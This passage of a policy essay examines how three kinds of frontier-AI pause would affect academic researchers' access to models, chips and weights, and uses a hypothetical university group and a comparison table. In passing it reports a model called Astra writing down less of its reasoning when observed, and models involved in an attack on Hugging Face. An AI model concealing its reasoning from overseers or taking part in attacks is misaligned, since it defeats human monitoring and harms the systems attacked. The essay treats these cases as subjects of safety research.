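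Cheaper chip rentals would mainly help academics who have money for renting, and most academics surveyed in 2024 had none. A group with $100,000 could rent 40,000 H100-hours at $2.50 each, enough to train two models like those in the filtering experiment. At half the price, it could train five. Most of the surveyed academics instead used machines their universities owned, which cost much less over time. An eight-chip A100 machine cost under $200,000 to buy, compared with about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Universities could therefore gain a lot if paused companies sold off older chips, as long as the rules let universities buy them.

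### How it could hurt

A model can become harder to study as soon as someone decides it is dangerous. The best evidence is the Trump administration's actions in the summer of 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers because officials thought it had similar capabilities. An outside researcher halfway through an experiment on Mythos 5 would have had to stop and wait.

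OpenAI did something similar without being told to. One of the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI says it then deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and "restricted it from research access". That was a prudent response to a break-in, but it also denied access to people who might have learned what caused some of the most important misbehaviour on record.

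Mother Jones reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate the attack. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people. So a few evaluators gained much deeper access in the same year that ordinary researchers sometimes could no longer even ask questions. If governments paused frontier AI because they feared the best models, the pause could easily push both trends further.

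Paused companies would have their own reason to restrict access to their models. A stolen frontier model normally loses much of its value within a year or so, because better ones come out. It would keep its value throughout a long pause, and the company that lost it couldn't recover by training a successor. The company might therefore decide that even a carefully built interface for academics was too risky.

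Secrecy about methods is harder to predict. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it could help other developers, and that concern seems less pressing if none of them may use it. But rivals could save the information until the pause ended, and someone running a secret project could use it immediately. Under MIRI's draft treaty, some of it would be illegal to publish anyway.

A cap could also stop open-weight developers before they caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times what their treaty would allow for a new model. If matching the frozen frontier takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, and better methods cut this by two-thirds each year, open developers would need about two years to match it under a cap of 10^25 FLOP and about four under a cap of 10^24. But the treaty would also restrict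 research on better methods, so they might never match it.

Researchers would keep the open models that already exist. Those models would stay four months behind the frontier, but in a ten-year pause that may be only a small handicap for most research, unless the behaviour that worries people first appeared in those four months. Astra's tendency to write down less of its reasoning when someone is watching could be an example.

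A government that had stopped frontier training because models as capable as Astra are so good at hacking would be unlikely to let anyone publish the weights of one, since nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. The faster open developers approached the frozen frontier, the more likely the government would be to extend the rules to stop them.

Large university computers would become monitored sites under the treaty, because they have far more than 16 chips. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Universities could probably accept that, but their machines are unusually hard to monitor. A company's cluster may serve one model to customers all day, whereas a university's may run thousands of small jobs for hundreds of people, and many of those jobs involve training. Some students surveyed in 2024 already waited two or three days for chips,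 and they would wait longer if inspectors had to understand each job.

### One university group under three pauses

A hypothetical research group consists of a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and three PhD students who study why models hide their reasoning. They own eight H100s and have $100,000 a year for everything else they need to run. They query closed models and do the rest of their work on open ones.

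A pause by one company, such as Anthropic's delay of its next model, changes almost nothing for universities and nonprofits. They can still query Claude, and their results still look dated as rival companies release new models. During a six-week delay, developers of open models could make up about a third of their four-month gap, but only relative to Anthropic. Universities and nonprofits gain if the company uses the time to invite outsiders in. Anthropic has done this for METR, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it is talking to several other organisations but describes no general scheme for academics.

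A FLOP cap with MIRI's limits would restrict the group's own machine only lightly. Its eight H100s fall below the limit on unmonitored chips and would take about 37 days of continuous training to reach the threshold above which training needs approval. The students could fine-tune small models and study their internals much as they do now. They would need inspectors' consent for anything like the filtering experiment, and they might not be allowed to publish a method that also made models more capable. Closed models would stay on sale and change more slowly, which would help a student whose work takes four years.

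Under a chip-based pause, the group does well at first and worse later. Factories switch to chips that can only run approved models, so asking those models questions may become very cheap, but the companies that own them could keep the saving. The Berkeley academics writing in Mint warn that frontier developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulate them. Then the authorities phase out the old chips, including the group's eight H100s. After that, the students have to apply to one of the proposed scientific preserves whenever they want to retrain a model. If a project needs ten rounds of retraining and the students wait two weeks for each, the waiting alone takes almost five months.

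| | One company pauses | FLOP cap with MIRI's limits | Chip-based pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to closed models | As now | As now, with models that change less | Cheaper if governments control prices |
| Fine-tuning through a company | As now, if the company still offers it | Allowed within the caps | Only on old chips or at a preserve |
| Reading internals | Open models, which keep improving | Open models, mostly those that already exist | Depends on the new chips' design |
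| Holding and changing weights | As now | Small changes need no approval | Needs a preserve once the old chips are gone |
| How long results describe the newest models | Months | Years | Years |

The group would probably choose the FLOP cap, unless its subject turned out to need large training runs or officials classed its findings as capabilities research. A group that only tests models by questioning them might prefer the chip-based pause. Neither group would learn much more about why Astra hides its reasoning unless OpenAI let it see the full logs and the model's internals. None of the three pauses would require OpenAI to do that, but a government that can order a company to stop training could also order it to open a research interface to its existing models.
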